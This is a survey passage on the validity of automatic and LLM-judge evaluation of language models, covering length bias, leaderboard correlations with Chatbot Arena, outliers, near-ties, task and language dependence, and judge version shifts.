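Chatbot Arena's ranking became the usual standard for checking automatic leaderboards. In AlpacaEval, one of the best known of these, a model answers 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its expected win rate. This score was easy to raise. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model itself to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

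Their remedy, in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, is to ask what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model effect + length effect × tanh(standardised difference in length) + instruction effect

Because tanh flattens out, very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. Setting the length term to zero then gives a corrected win rate. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If longer answers are better because they are more complete, the correction also removes some credit for real quality.

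Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts that users had submitted to Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced it and criticized the use of rank correlations to judge benchmarks. MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.899 with Chatbot Arena, but scored 22.6% on a measure that gives credit only for pairs of models that both rankings separate clearly. Arena-Hard scored 90.8% on the same measure, at a cost of about $20 per model.

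These studies each validated one leaderboard with its own judge. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges on the same task, which was to score 63 models' answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. Ten LLMs, each used in four ways, made up 40 of the judges, and the other eight were reward models. The LLMs scored each answer from 0 to 100, gave it one of five verbal grades, compared it with a fixed model's answer, or were asked whether it was good, with the probability of "yes" as the score. The study averaged or otherwise combined each judge's 500 scores per model and compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's.

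The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal grades, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it ordered about 91% of pairs of models as the voters did. Several reward models with 8 billion parameters did almost as well. How the LLM was asked for a score mattered nearly as much as which LLM was asked. Judges that did better on single pairs of answers in RewardBench were not always better at ranking models.

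Gera and colleagues also found that many judges exaggerate the gaps between models, whereas the judge in the formula above shrinks them. Where voters preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. One likely reason is that voters differ in taste and sometimes make mistakes, which pulls human win rates towards 50%. Judges may also recognise strong models by some feature of their style. A judge can therefore rank models well and still give win rates that differ from human ones. The errors also varied by model. Most judges favoured Athene-70B, often ranking it first, while the judges' median rank for an older GPT-4 was 38, compared with 27th among voters.

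The 0.83 is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of judge, prompt and averaging method. But the voters had not seen the 500 prompts or the answers that the judges scored, so some of the mismatch may come from the difference in questions.

### One bad model can create a correlation

The correlation between human and automatic scores across models depends heavily on which models are included. If people give four models 70, 72, 74 and 76 points and an automatic evaluator gives them 50, 52, 52 and 50, Pearson's r is 0. Adding a much worse fifth model, with 30 points from people and 10 from the evaluator, raises the correlation to 0.99, although the evaluator is no better at telling the first four apart.

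Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found this happening in machine translation and describe it in *Tangled up in BLEU*. They used the 2019 data from WMT, the conference whose yearly comparison of evaluators also supplied the data on ties. To find outliers they looked only at the human scores, and removed any system that was too far from the median, measured against the typical distance from it. Two of the 22 English–German systems were outliers:

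| Evaluator (English–German) | r, all 22 systems | r, without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference translation, had in effect only separated two bad systems from the rest. The outliers also hid differences between evaluators. BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1 until the outliers were removed. For English–Kazakh, removing them lowered BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.85 to 0.58.

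Removing outliers can also raise the correlation. BLEU's rose from 0.83 to 0.97 for Gujarati–English, where most evaluators had scored a bad system too highly. Reporting only the figure without outliers would conceal that mistake, so both figures belong in a report, preferably with a plot.

Correlations with human judgments are also unreliable when they are calculated from only a few systems. Earlier work had found that correlations fell, sometimes below zero, among the best few systems, which suggested that automatic evaluators fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues calculated correlations for successive groups of four systems in the German–English ranking. BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 for the systems ranked 2nd to 5th but −1 for the top four, although the two groups differ by only one system. They concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to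 show whether evaluators get worse as translations get better.

The 0.998 that Wang and colleagues reported for ROUGE-L came from a mix of models and baselines, so it calls for the same caution.

### Near-ties

Rank correlations limit the influence of a single outlier, but they still give an evaluator credit for ranking pairs of models that are easy to tell apart. Most pairs are easy in a set of dozens of models released over a year or two, but a developer who has changed one training setting usually compares two models of similar quality.

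Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) therefore recalculated Kendall's tau in *The Progress Illusion* using only pairs of models whose scores differ by less than a margin. They set the margin to the typical improvement that recent papers had claimed on each leaderboard, and used Chatbot Arena as the human standard:

| Leaderboard | Tau, all pairs | Margin, in the leaderboard's points | Tau, close pairs |
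|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 |

A tau of 0.196 means that the leaderboard orders only about 60% of close pairs the same way voters do, compared with 50% for guessing. A claimed gain of two points is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

The judge is only partly responsible for these low figures. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so sampling alone could reverse the order of many pairs of models less than two points apart. Chatbot Arena's order of close models is also uncertain. The low figures show that the comparison as a whole cannot settle small differences, but not how much better a perfect judge would do. More prompts would reduce the sampling error but not any bias towards one of the models.

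### Judges and voters on the same answers

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests the common view that LLM judges can disagree with people on many single answers and still rank models well. Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and had five LLMs judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. In each comparison, a person had voted for one of the two answers. Unlike in JuStRank, the judges and people saw the same prompts and answers.

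Nine models make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.889 means 34 pairs in the voters' order. Votes showed a statistically clear winner in 23 of the 33 pairs that met directly:

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs in the human order, of 36 | Correct among the judge's clear conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 | 22 of 23 |
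| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 | 7 of 14 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku show how errors in individual verdicts can cancel out in a ranking. Their kappas are low, partly because every tie they declared counted as a mismatch, but their rankings nearly match the voters' rankings. Just 25 verdicts were enough to reproduce the voters' preference in 22 of the 23 pairs, while people needed 50 or more votes in eight pairs.

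The other three judges show that cancellation is not guaranteed. Across all five, the median tau was 0.667, below the 0.8 Han and Kim predicted. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus did not settle on the voters' preference in 8 of the 23 pairs, and Luna did not in 16. The judges' win rates for these pairs were on the wrong side of 50% or very close to it, so more verdicts would mostly have confirmed the wrong answer. Luna ran with reasoning off, which may explain its poor result.

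A second judge was of limited use as a check. Luna and Haiku agreed on a winner for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and they were right on 7 of those. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including one that both got wrong. Han and Kim also point out that nine models are too few to distinguish systematic errors from random ones by tau alone.

Specialised tasks give mixed results. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, replacing the judge shifted the scores of 12 systems but not their order. This shows only that the judges agreed with each other on the ranking. On the 15 machine-written solutions that humans also graded, the main judge's scores differed from the human grades by an average of 13 points out of 100. The judge may be usable for ranking systems but not for estimating pass rates. On ideas for marketing campaigns, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that judges'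 rankings of models typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often changed the order of the models.

A judge's average scores can also be close to people's even when it agrees poorly with them on single answers, as the Linköping group found on some tasks. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which is about judging search results, therefore recommends reporting agreement on single labels alongside any correlation between rankings.

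Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, has made the most thorough recent case for machine ranking. Since July 2026, its AutoEval system has given new models a provisional score within an hour. A reward model trained on millions of human votes compares the new model's answers to real users' prompts with existing answers, and Arena uses the results in the ranking in place of votes. To test the system, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to April 2026 and applied it to more than 40 models released later. The rank correlation between the system's scores and the eventual human scores exceeded 0.98.

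Arena found that AutoEval picked the better model in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart and in all pairs more than 15 points apart. A 10-point lead on Arena's scale means winning only about 51.4% of votes, so AutoEval can detect small differences. Human votes could not separate models within 5 points of each other. Testing on later models also addresses a weakness of earlier studies, which chose and validated judges on the same models. But the makers of these later models had not yet had the chance to train against AutoEval.

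### Chatbot Arena as the human standard

Nearly all of these studies treat Chatbot Arena's ranking as what people think. It rests on a great many votes, more than 82 million by June 2026 according to Arena. The Bradley–Terry model turns them into scores by assuming that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two models' scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of j − score of i) / 400))

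In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that the site's policies distort these scores. Some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if all versions are equally good, the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. The paper also reports that the site had dropped 205 of 243 public models from the comparisons without notice, and that some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons and others' in about 3%. Companies whose models appear more often get more user prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

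Arena replied that any company may test several versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary choice of spread. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also objected that the training experiment provides no direct evidence about human votes, because Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge.

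Both sides have an interest, since Arena runs the leaderboard and most of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on it. Arena has the better argument about the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got 1,052 and 1,069 points, each with a margin of about 21 points, so the difference is ordinary noise. But noise alone can produce a selection effect. With a standard error of 11 points, publishing the better of two identical entries adds about 6 points on average. A distortion of 6 to 11 points can change the order at the top of the leaderboard, where models are close, but would barely move a correlation across 40 or 60 models of very different quality. The objection about training data is harder to dismiss, because a company that trains on the prompts may improve more on the leaderboard than elsewhere.

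The method of combining votes also affects the ranking. Xu and colleagues took real Chatbot Arena votes and ranked models only by their results against a single opponent, as AlpacaEval does. For the ten opponents they tried, the resulting rankings had a tau of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the official Arena ranking. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline, gave the lowest tau. Some of the mismatch arises because these rankings use far fewer votes.

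*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences. Dubois and colleagues had similarly called Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because visitors may respond to surface features and miss factual errors. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena which found that when twelve LLM judges all chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the judges share a bias or the voters often choose badly, and one vote per comparison is not enough to tell which.

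In July 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as preference. For a developer who wants to know which chatbot visitors will like, the original preference ranking is close to a direct measurement. But even a judge that reproduced that ranking perfectly would need checking against verified answers before the developer could use it to find out which model answers correctly.

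## Whether validity carries over between tasks

ROUGE-L's correlation of 0.998 with human scores came from averages over many kinds of task, so it doesn't show whether the metric works for a particular kind, such as writing titles or spotting contradictions. Doostmohammadi and colleagues checked ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GPT-4 separately on 20 tasks from the same collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

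### Twenty tasks in two languages

The tasks included identifying which person a pronoun refers to and writing a title for a text. The published averages imply that 13 tasks called for a short answer, such as a label or a name, and 7 for a longer one, such as a paraphrase. GPT-3.5 translated the test set's 300 prompts, 15 per task, into Swedish.

The answers came from three base models: Llama 2 with 7 and with 13 billion parameters, trained almost entirely on English, and GPT-SW3 with 6.7 billion, trained mainly on Nordic languages and English. The group made three versions of each, tuned on English instructions, a Swedish translation of those instructions, or an even mixture of the two. Models tuned on one language answered prompts in that language, and models tuned on the mixture answered prompts in both, which gives 12 combinations of base model, tuning data and prompt language.

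Three bilingual raters graded every answer with the reference answers in front of them. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.63. The group considered correctness the most important criterion and used it for its main results. The 12 combinations averaged between 32 and 47 points out of 100 on correctness, so there were many mistakes to find.

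GPT-4 graded everything twice, once with the reference answer in its prompt and once without. These are the pairwise accuracies for correctness:

| Evaluator | English, short | English, long | English, all | Swedish, short | Swedish, long | Swedish, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with references | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
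| BERTScore | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 without references | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

On short English answers, ROUGE-L came within four points of GPT-4 at almost no cost. On long answers every evaluator did much worse.

How much worse the long-answer results are depends on how often people rated two answers equally. An evaluator that called every pair a tie would score the share of human ties, which averaged 0.557 over the 20 English tasks. Three of the four English long-answer figures are below that, and GPT-4 with references is barely above it. But people may have tied fewer of the long answers, though with three grades the share cannot fall much below a third. GPT-4 with references covers 38% of the distance from one third to a perfect score, but 6% of the distance from 0.557.

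Kendall's tau, which gives no credit for ties, confirms the drop. Between short and long answers, it fell from 0.92 to 0.48 for GPT-4 with references and from 0.83 to 0.31 for ROUGE-L. Both values remain positive on long answers, so the evaluators still agree with human judgments to some extent.

On long answers, GPT-4 was sometimes stricter than the human raters and sometimes more lenient. It was stricter when the task was to write a title, name the subject of a politician's speech or build a sentence from given parts. The group suspects that it relied too heavily on the reference and marked down good answers that differed from it. GPT-4 was too lenient when the task was to reword a question as much as possible. It often gave a 3 to an answer that only changed "bring" to "take" in a question about a mountain bike. Such errors don't show up in averages. GPT-4's mean correctness score for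 a combination differed from the human mean by only 1.3 points out of 100.

Without references, GPT-4's accuracy on English fell from 0.81 to 0.62, mainly because it identified fewer wrong answers. It gave a 1 to 88% of the answers that people graded 1 when it had references, but to only 65% without them. Its agreement on fully correct answers hardly changed (81% with references, 84% without). The comparison puts GPT-4 at a slight disadvantage because the raters kept their reference answers, but it matches the usual situation of a developer who wants to score open-ended answers and has no references to provide.

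GPT-4 with references did as well in Swedish as in English, but ROUGE-L did worse, partly because the models sometimes replied with a synonym of the right label, such as *sannolikt* ("probable") for *troligt* ("likely"). Doostmohammadi and colleagues also report a drop of 0.044 for GPT-4 without references, but their detailed results show a drop only for short answers. On long answers, GPT-4 without references did better in Swedish, and the overall difference was 0.002.

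### A wrong label that scores two thirds

One of the short-answer tasks shows how a metric can be usable for one purpose and useless for another on the same data. A model reads two sentences, A and B, and has to answer "B entails A", "B contradicts A" or "B neutral A". Suppose the first label is right:

| Answer | Correct | Words in common, in order | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
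| B entails A | yes | 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| B contradicts A | no | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| A follows from B | yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.29 |

If a model always uses one of the three labels, its average score is

ROUGE-L = 2/3 + accuracy / 3

A model that is always wrong therefore scores 0.67, while a model that is right 60% of the time on a task whose labels share no words scores 0.60. A developer who compares the two scores will think the first task is going better. Another task in the study, with the labels "Plausible" and "Not Plausible", has the same defect.

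ROUGE-L still works here for ranking models that keep to the labels, because a right label always scores higher than a wrong one. The ranking becomes unreliable once a model answers in its own words. For example, a model that always wrote "A follows from B" would be right every time but score lower than one that always picked the wrong label.

### Twenty datasets and eleven judges

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested LLM judges on a wider range of material. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, consists of 20 existing datasets with human ratings of more than 70,000 items. Eleven models labelled or graded the items, where possible with the instructions that the human raters had received. For GPT-4o, which did best overall, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.28 on datasets with labels, and Spearman's rho averaged 0.50 on datasets with grades. Single datasets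 were far from these averages:

| Dataset | What people judged | Statistic | GPT-4o | One rater against the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Which answer follows the instruction | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| LLMBar, adversarial | The same, with misleading wrong answers | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| QAGS | Whether a summary is true to its source | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Inferential strategies | Whether a logical argument is sound | kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
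| Medical-safety | How risky medical advice is | kappa | 0.01 | – |
| DICES-990 | Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recipe-generation | Six qualities of a recipe | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Topical Chat | Four qualities of a chat reply | rho | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The last column gives higher values than the human ceiling defined earlier because it compares each rater with a panel mean that includes that rater's own grades. Even three raters with unrelated grades would each correlate with their joint mean at 1/√3 = 0.58. On Topical Chat the figure is 0.56, and alpha among the three raters is only 0.08. The raters agree so little that GPT-4o's 0.26 is hardly evidence against the model. The 0.42 for logical arguments is more worrying because the published human labels agree perfectly, but it would be less so if the annotators had settled their differences before publication.

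Nearly all the judges did worst on safety, partly because Bavaresco and colleagues substituted random labels when a judge gave no usable one. GPT-4o gave usable labels for only 35% of the medical items. On DICES the judges did answer, but they preferred "unsafe" or "unsure" to "safe". Correlations were also low throughout for ratings of how engaging a reply is. No model was best at everything. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on the plausibility of dialogue and the conciseness of recipes, and two open Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency.

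In JUDGE-BENCH, all the judges correlated better with non-experts' grades than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, as LLMs do, but call this speculative. However, the non-experts graded news summaries and the plausibility of dialogue, while the experts graded translations, reasoning and chat replies. On SummEval, where crowdworkers and experts graded the same summaries, Cong and colleagues found that judges were closer to the experts. So the JUDGE-BENCH result may reflect the tasks more than the graders' expertise. Task differences may also explain another JUDGE-BENCH finding, that judges agree with people better on text written by people than on text written by machines.

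In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues found a narrower range across eight datasets. With a full rubric in the prompt, the correlation with human grades, averaged over several judges, ranged from 0.15 on InstruSum, a set of summaries written to meet specific requests, to 0.43 on Topical Chat. Topical Chat had the highest correlation in this study but one of the lowest in JUDGE-BENCH. The two studies used different judges, prompts and selections of criteria, and these choices can evidently matter as much as the dataset.

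Murugadoss and colleagues also scored texts by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, without asking the model for a grade. Perplexity tracked the human grades slightly better than the prompted judges did on SummEval (0.41 against 0.38), but far worse on Topical Chat (0.19 against 0.43). These averages cover slightly different sets of models because perplexities for the GPT models were missing.

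### Judging whether an answer follows instructions

It might be that the spread comes from mixing tasks as different as translation and medical safety. *ReIFE*, the study by Liu and colleagues, stays within one task: deciding which of two answers follows an instruction better. These are the accuracies with a simple prompt, averaged over both orders of the answers:

| | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
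|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | 90% | 95% | 81% | 100% (by selection) |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| o1-mini | 92.5% | 88.6% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.5% | 67.7% | 82.5% | 74.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0% | 32.4% | 72.2% | 66.9% |

In the adversarial set, the wrong answer looks better than the right one. For example, one prompt asks for the most common word in a sentence. The correct answer lists three words that each occur twice, while the wrong answer states in a well-formed sentence that the most common word is "humans", which occurs once. People agree with each other more on these pairs than on the MT-Bench pairs, but weak judges pick the right answer less often than chance.

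The rankings of 375 combinations of model and prompting method on LLMBar-Natural and MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, so a judge chosen on one would do well on the other. The correlation between MT-Bench and the adversarial set was only 0.63. Of the 38 general-purpose models that Liu and colleagues tested with the simple prompt, Qwen2.5 72B was the most accurate on MT-Bench but scored 21 points lower than o1-mini on the adversarial pairs.

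The effect of a prompt also depends on the dataset. With the prompt that Arena-Hard uses, GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on MT-Bench and lost 5.9 on InstruSum. The ranking of the models, however, barely depended on the prompt. Their accuracy with the simple prompt and their average over all 15 methods had a rank correlation of 0.98. A developer can therefore use one reasonable prompt to choose a judge model, but can't assume that a prompt that works on one dataset will work on another.

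### Other languages

Swedish is close to English and has plenty of text available, so automatic evaluation may work less well in other languages than the Linköping results suggest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where a check was needed. One group built a dialogue judge for five languages but checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no direct check, and three of these judged low-resource languages (those with little digital text).

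The direct tests the survey cites are not encouraging. In one, agreement with people dropped when judges graded answers one at a time, particularly in Bengali and Odia. In another, judges' consistency across 25 languages averaged a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. In a third, GPT-4 gave higher scores than people did when people disagreed, most of all in languages with less data or a non-Latin script. Such inflated scores would make a model look better in the languages where it is likely to be weakest.

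Rewording a rubric can affect LLM judges more in English than in another language. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had LLMs score school essays in Portuguese and English before and after rewording the rubric. The judges' ranking by strictness stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (tau 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). The essays and rubrics also differed between the two languages, so the contrast can't be attributed to language alone.

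### New versions of the same judge

The judge can change even when the task, criterion and language stay the same. Companies replace and withdraw models, and one of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable during the study. Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of models on the essays, each pair an older and a newer model from the same company. The average grade shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000, and agreement with human grades changed in four. A school that switched judges between two years could easily mistake such a shift for a change in its students.

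Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Older and newer versions of three open models scored proposals for machine-learning research, based on conference submissions whose flaws reviewers had recorded:

| Change of judge | Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Tau between old and new scores | Change in the top 30% |
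|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of this reshuffling would also occur if the same version scored the proposals twice. The new Mistral version, by contrast, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one and its lists of defects still separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores. On 48 code-review items, the same version still distinguished good from bad, so a developer who had checked it only on code review would not have found the problem.

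A new version of a judge can also be better yet produce scores that can't be compared directly with the old ones. The new Qwen and Gemma models, for example, separated flawed from sound proposals more clearly than the old models did, so their scores may be more valid. Zhang and Yang recommend converting the old scores to the new scale if only the average has moved, rescoring the old items if their order has changed, and not using the judge for that task if it no longer distinguishes between items.

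Newer versions of a judge model don't reliably agree better with people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7, on four datasets. None of the nine tests of one version against the next showed a statistically clear difference. Larger models did better only on some datasets, and only up to a point. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was right on 46% of LLMBar pairs, and the one with 32 billion was right on 68%. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, they were right on 78% and 77%, respectively.

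### The argument for checking each use

These results support an argument that validity depends on context:

1. Validity is a claim about a stated use of a score.
2. Agreement with people varies between tasks, by more than sampling error and differences in the human ceiling can explain.
3. No known feature of a task predicts this agreement well enough to make a check unnecessary.
4. So a developer has to check an evaluator for each new use.

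The first premise is Kane's account of validity. Borsboom's account leads to much the same checks, so the dispute is mostly about the second and third premises.

Many of the differences between single tasks could be noise, because the samples are small. In the Linköping study, a pairwise accuracy near 0.6 on one task has a standard error of up to about 0.18 if all answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the study can't show which evaluator is best for writing titles. The gap between short and long answers is much less likely to be noise. For GPT-4 with references it is 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.07 on the same pessimistic assumption. It was measured on only 20 tasks, though, and the seven with long answers are weak evidence about long answers in general. *ReIFE* and JUDGE-BENCH also found large differences, with hundreds of items per dataset, so small samples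 can't explain all of the variation.

An automatic judge sometimes does badly because people disagree with each other, as on Topical Chat. Morabito and colleagues checked their judge against three raters per task. Agreement among the raters, and between the raters and the judge, was highest when the task was to reproduce a given image and lower for outreach messages and funny acronyms.

On other tasks, a judge's agreement with people differs from people's agreement with one another. Yang and colleagues held out one annotator at a time and measured how well that person and the best judge each agreed with the remaining annotators. On PandaLM, the judge reached a kappa of 0.75 and people reached 0.92. On a set of technical questions, the judge reached 0.62 and people 0.56. In *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personal assistants, two people scored 48 samples and were within 0.25 of each other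 on 47 of them. The judge was within 0.25 of their average on 33. Similarly, on the adversarial pairs in *ReIFE*, people agree 95% of the time and GPT-4o is right 84.5% of the time.

The criterion matters even when everything else is constant. In the comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, the same judges came close to the human level of agreement on task quality but not on the two subjective rubrics. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and an LLM ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 over 21 criteria. (Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.)

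**Outdated judges.** The figures from the three broad studies are poor estimates of what a current judge can do, because the studies used models from 2024 or earlier. JUDGE-BENCH also allowed its commercial models only five tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which left no room for reasoning. The spread between datasets may also shrink as judges improve. In *ReIFE*, the spread was 48 points for Llama 2 70B and 14 for o1-mini.

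The problem hasn't vanished, though. The results from Yang and colleagues and from *PAST-Bench* come from judges in use in 2026. The 2026 audit of 21 judges also found large changes in rank between benchmarks, and in Han and Kim's test Claude Opus 5.5 matched the voters' ranking less closely than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. This objection is a good reason to distrust old numbers, including favourable ones, which makes a fresh check more necessary.

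Some features of a task clearly do help predict whether a judge will agree with people, which makes the third premise the weakest of the three. Agreement is high when the answer is short and the judge has a reference, and in the Linköping study it was equally high in both languages. Agreement also tends to be high when a rater can verify the requirements one by one. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate mobile phones, a judge that worked through a list of criteria agreed with people on 97 of 100 runs about whether the agent had completed the task (kappa 0.94). In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge with grading notes checked whether agents had reached each subgoal and had kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, although the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

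But each of these features has exceptions. The soundness of a logical argument is highly checkable, yet GPT-4o's kappa was 0.42. The adversarial pairs have clear right answers and still mislead many judges. In the Linköping study, GPT-4 fell to 0.69 on short answers without a reference. Conversely, GPT-4o graded recipes about as well as people did, although several criteria, such as fluency and overall quality, are partly matters of taste. Researchers have mostly identified these features after seeing their results. A fair test would predict a judge's agreement on new tasks from the tasks' features alone, before collecting the human ratings.

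### How much of the conclusion survives

Evidence about an evaluator sometimes carries over from one task to another. GPT-4 with reference answers judged as well in Swedish as in English, and judges that did well on LLMBar's natural pairs mostly did well on MT-Bench. Even before collecting any human ratings, someone who plans to grade short factual answers against a reference has good reason to expect automatic evaluation to work.

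Developers can use earlier results to predict how well an automatic judge will agree with human raters, then test that prediction on the new task, criterion and language. The same applies to a new prompt or a new version of the judge. Earlier results also help developers decide how large the test should be. If they expect 90% agreement, 100 randomly chosen answers with human ratings give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish 90% agreement from 70%, but not from 85%.

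When only the version of the judge has changed, the check can take even less work because the old human ratings remain usable. In Sunkavalli's study, having both versions score the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift took about 100 essays. Zhang and Yang propose calling the judge about 200 times on a fixed set of items of known quality. The check takes the most work when the judge scores long answers without references, in a language in which nobody has compared it with people. Past results then give little reason to trust the judge, and the developer may need nearly as many human ratings as the judge was supposed to save.

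## Reference answers, rubrics and the judge's own ability

Judging is easier with a reference answer in the prompt, because the judge only has to decide whether two texts give the same answer. Without a reference, it has to work out the answer itself or recognise a good one, and either task can exceed its ability. This probably explains most of the drop in GPT-4's accuracy when Doostmohammadi and colleagues removed the references.

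### Grading by comparing, checking and solving

Suppose a model is asked which two prime numbers multiply to 8,633 and answers 89 and 97. A judge with the reference answer can compare the two pairs of numbers, and a judge without it can still multiply 89 by 97, which is much easier than finding the factors. But if the question is about the year of an obscure treaty, a judge without the reference either knows the year or has to guess from how plausible the answer looks.

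In cases like the treaty, the judge's own knowledge limits its grading. Say a judge can answer a share c of the questions correctly, and passes every answer that matches its own. Let q be the chance that the judge and the model give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, then

- share of right answers that pass: a = c
- share of wrong answers that pass: b = (1 − c) × q

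With c = 0.7 and q = 0.5, a is 0.70 and b is 0.15. A true gap of 10 points between two models then shrinks to 10 × (0.70 − 0.15) = 5.5 points.

Mistakes are rarely independent, though, because hard questions tend to be hard for every model. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the judge knows the answers to exactly the same 70. Model B gets those 70 right and 10 more. If q is again 0.5, the scores are:

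| | Right answers | Passes where the judge is right | Passes where the judge is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 70 | 15 of 30 | 85 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 10 of 30 | 80 |

The judge ranks the weaker model, A, above B. It marks B's ten extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, and it accepts some of A's mistakes because it makes the same ones. With correct reference answers, the same judge could grade both models properly, even though B can answer more of the questions correctly than the judge can.

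A reference answer that the judge writes itself, as in Zheng and colleagues' method for mathematics, is limited by the judge's ability to solve the problem. It can still help, because the judge solves the problem before reading an answer that may be confidently worded but wrong.

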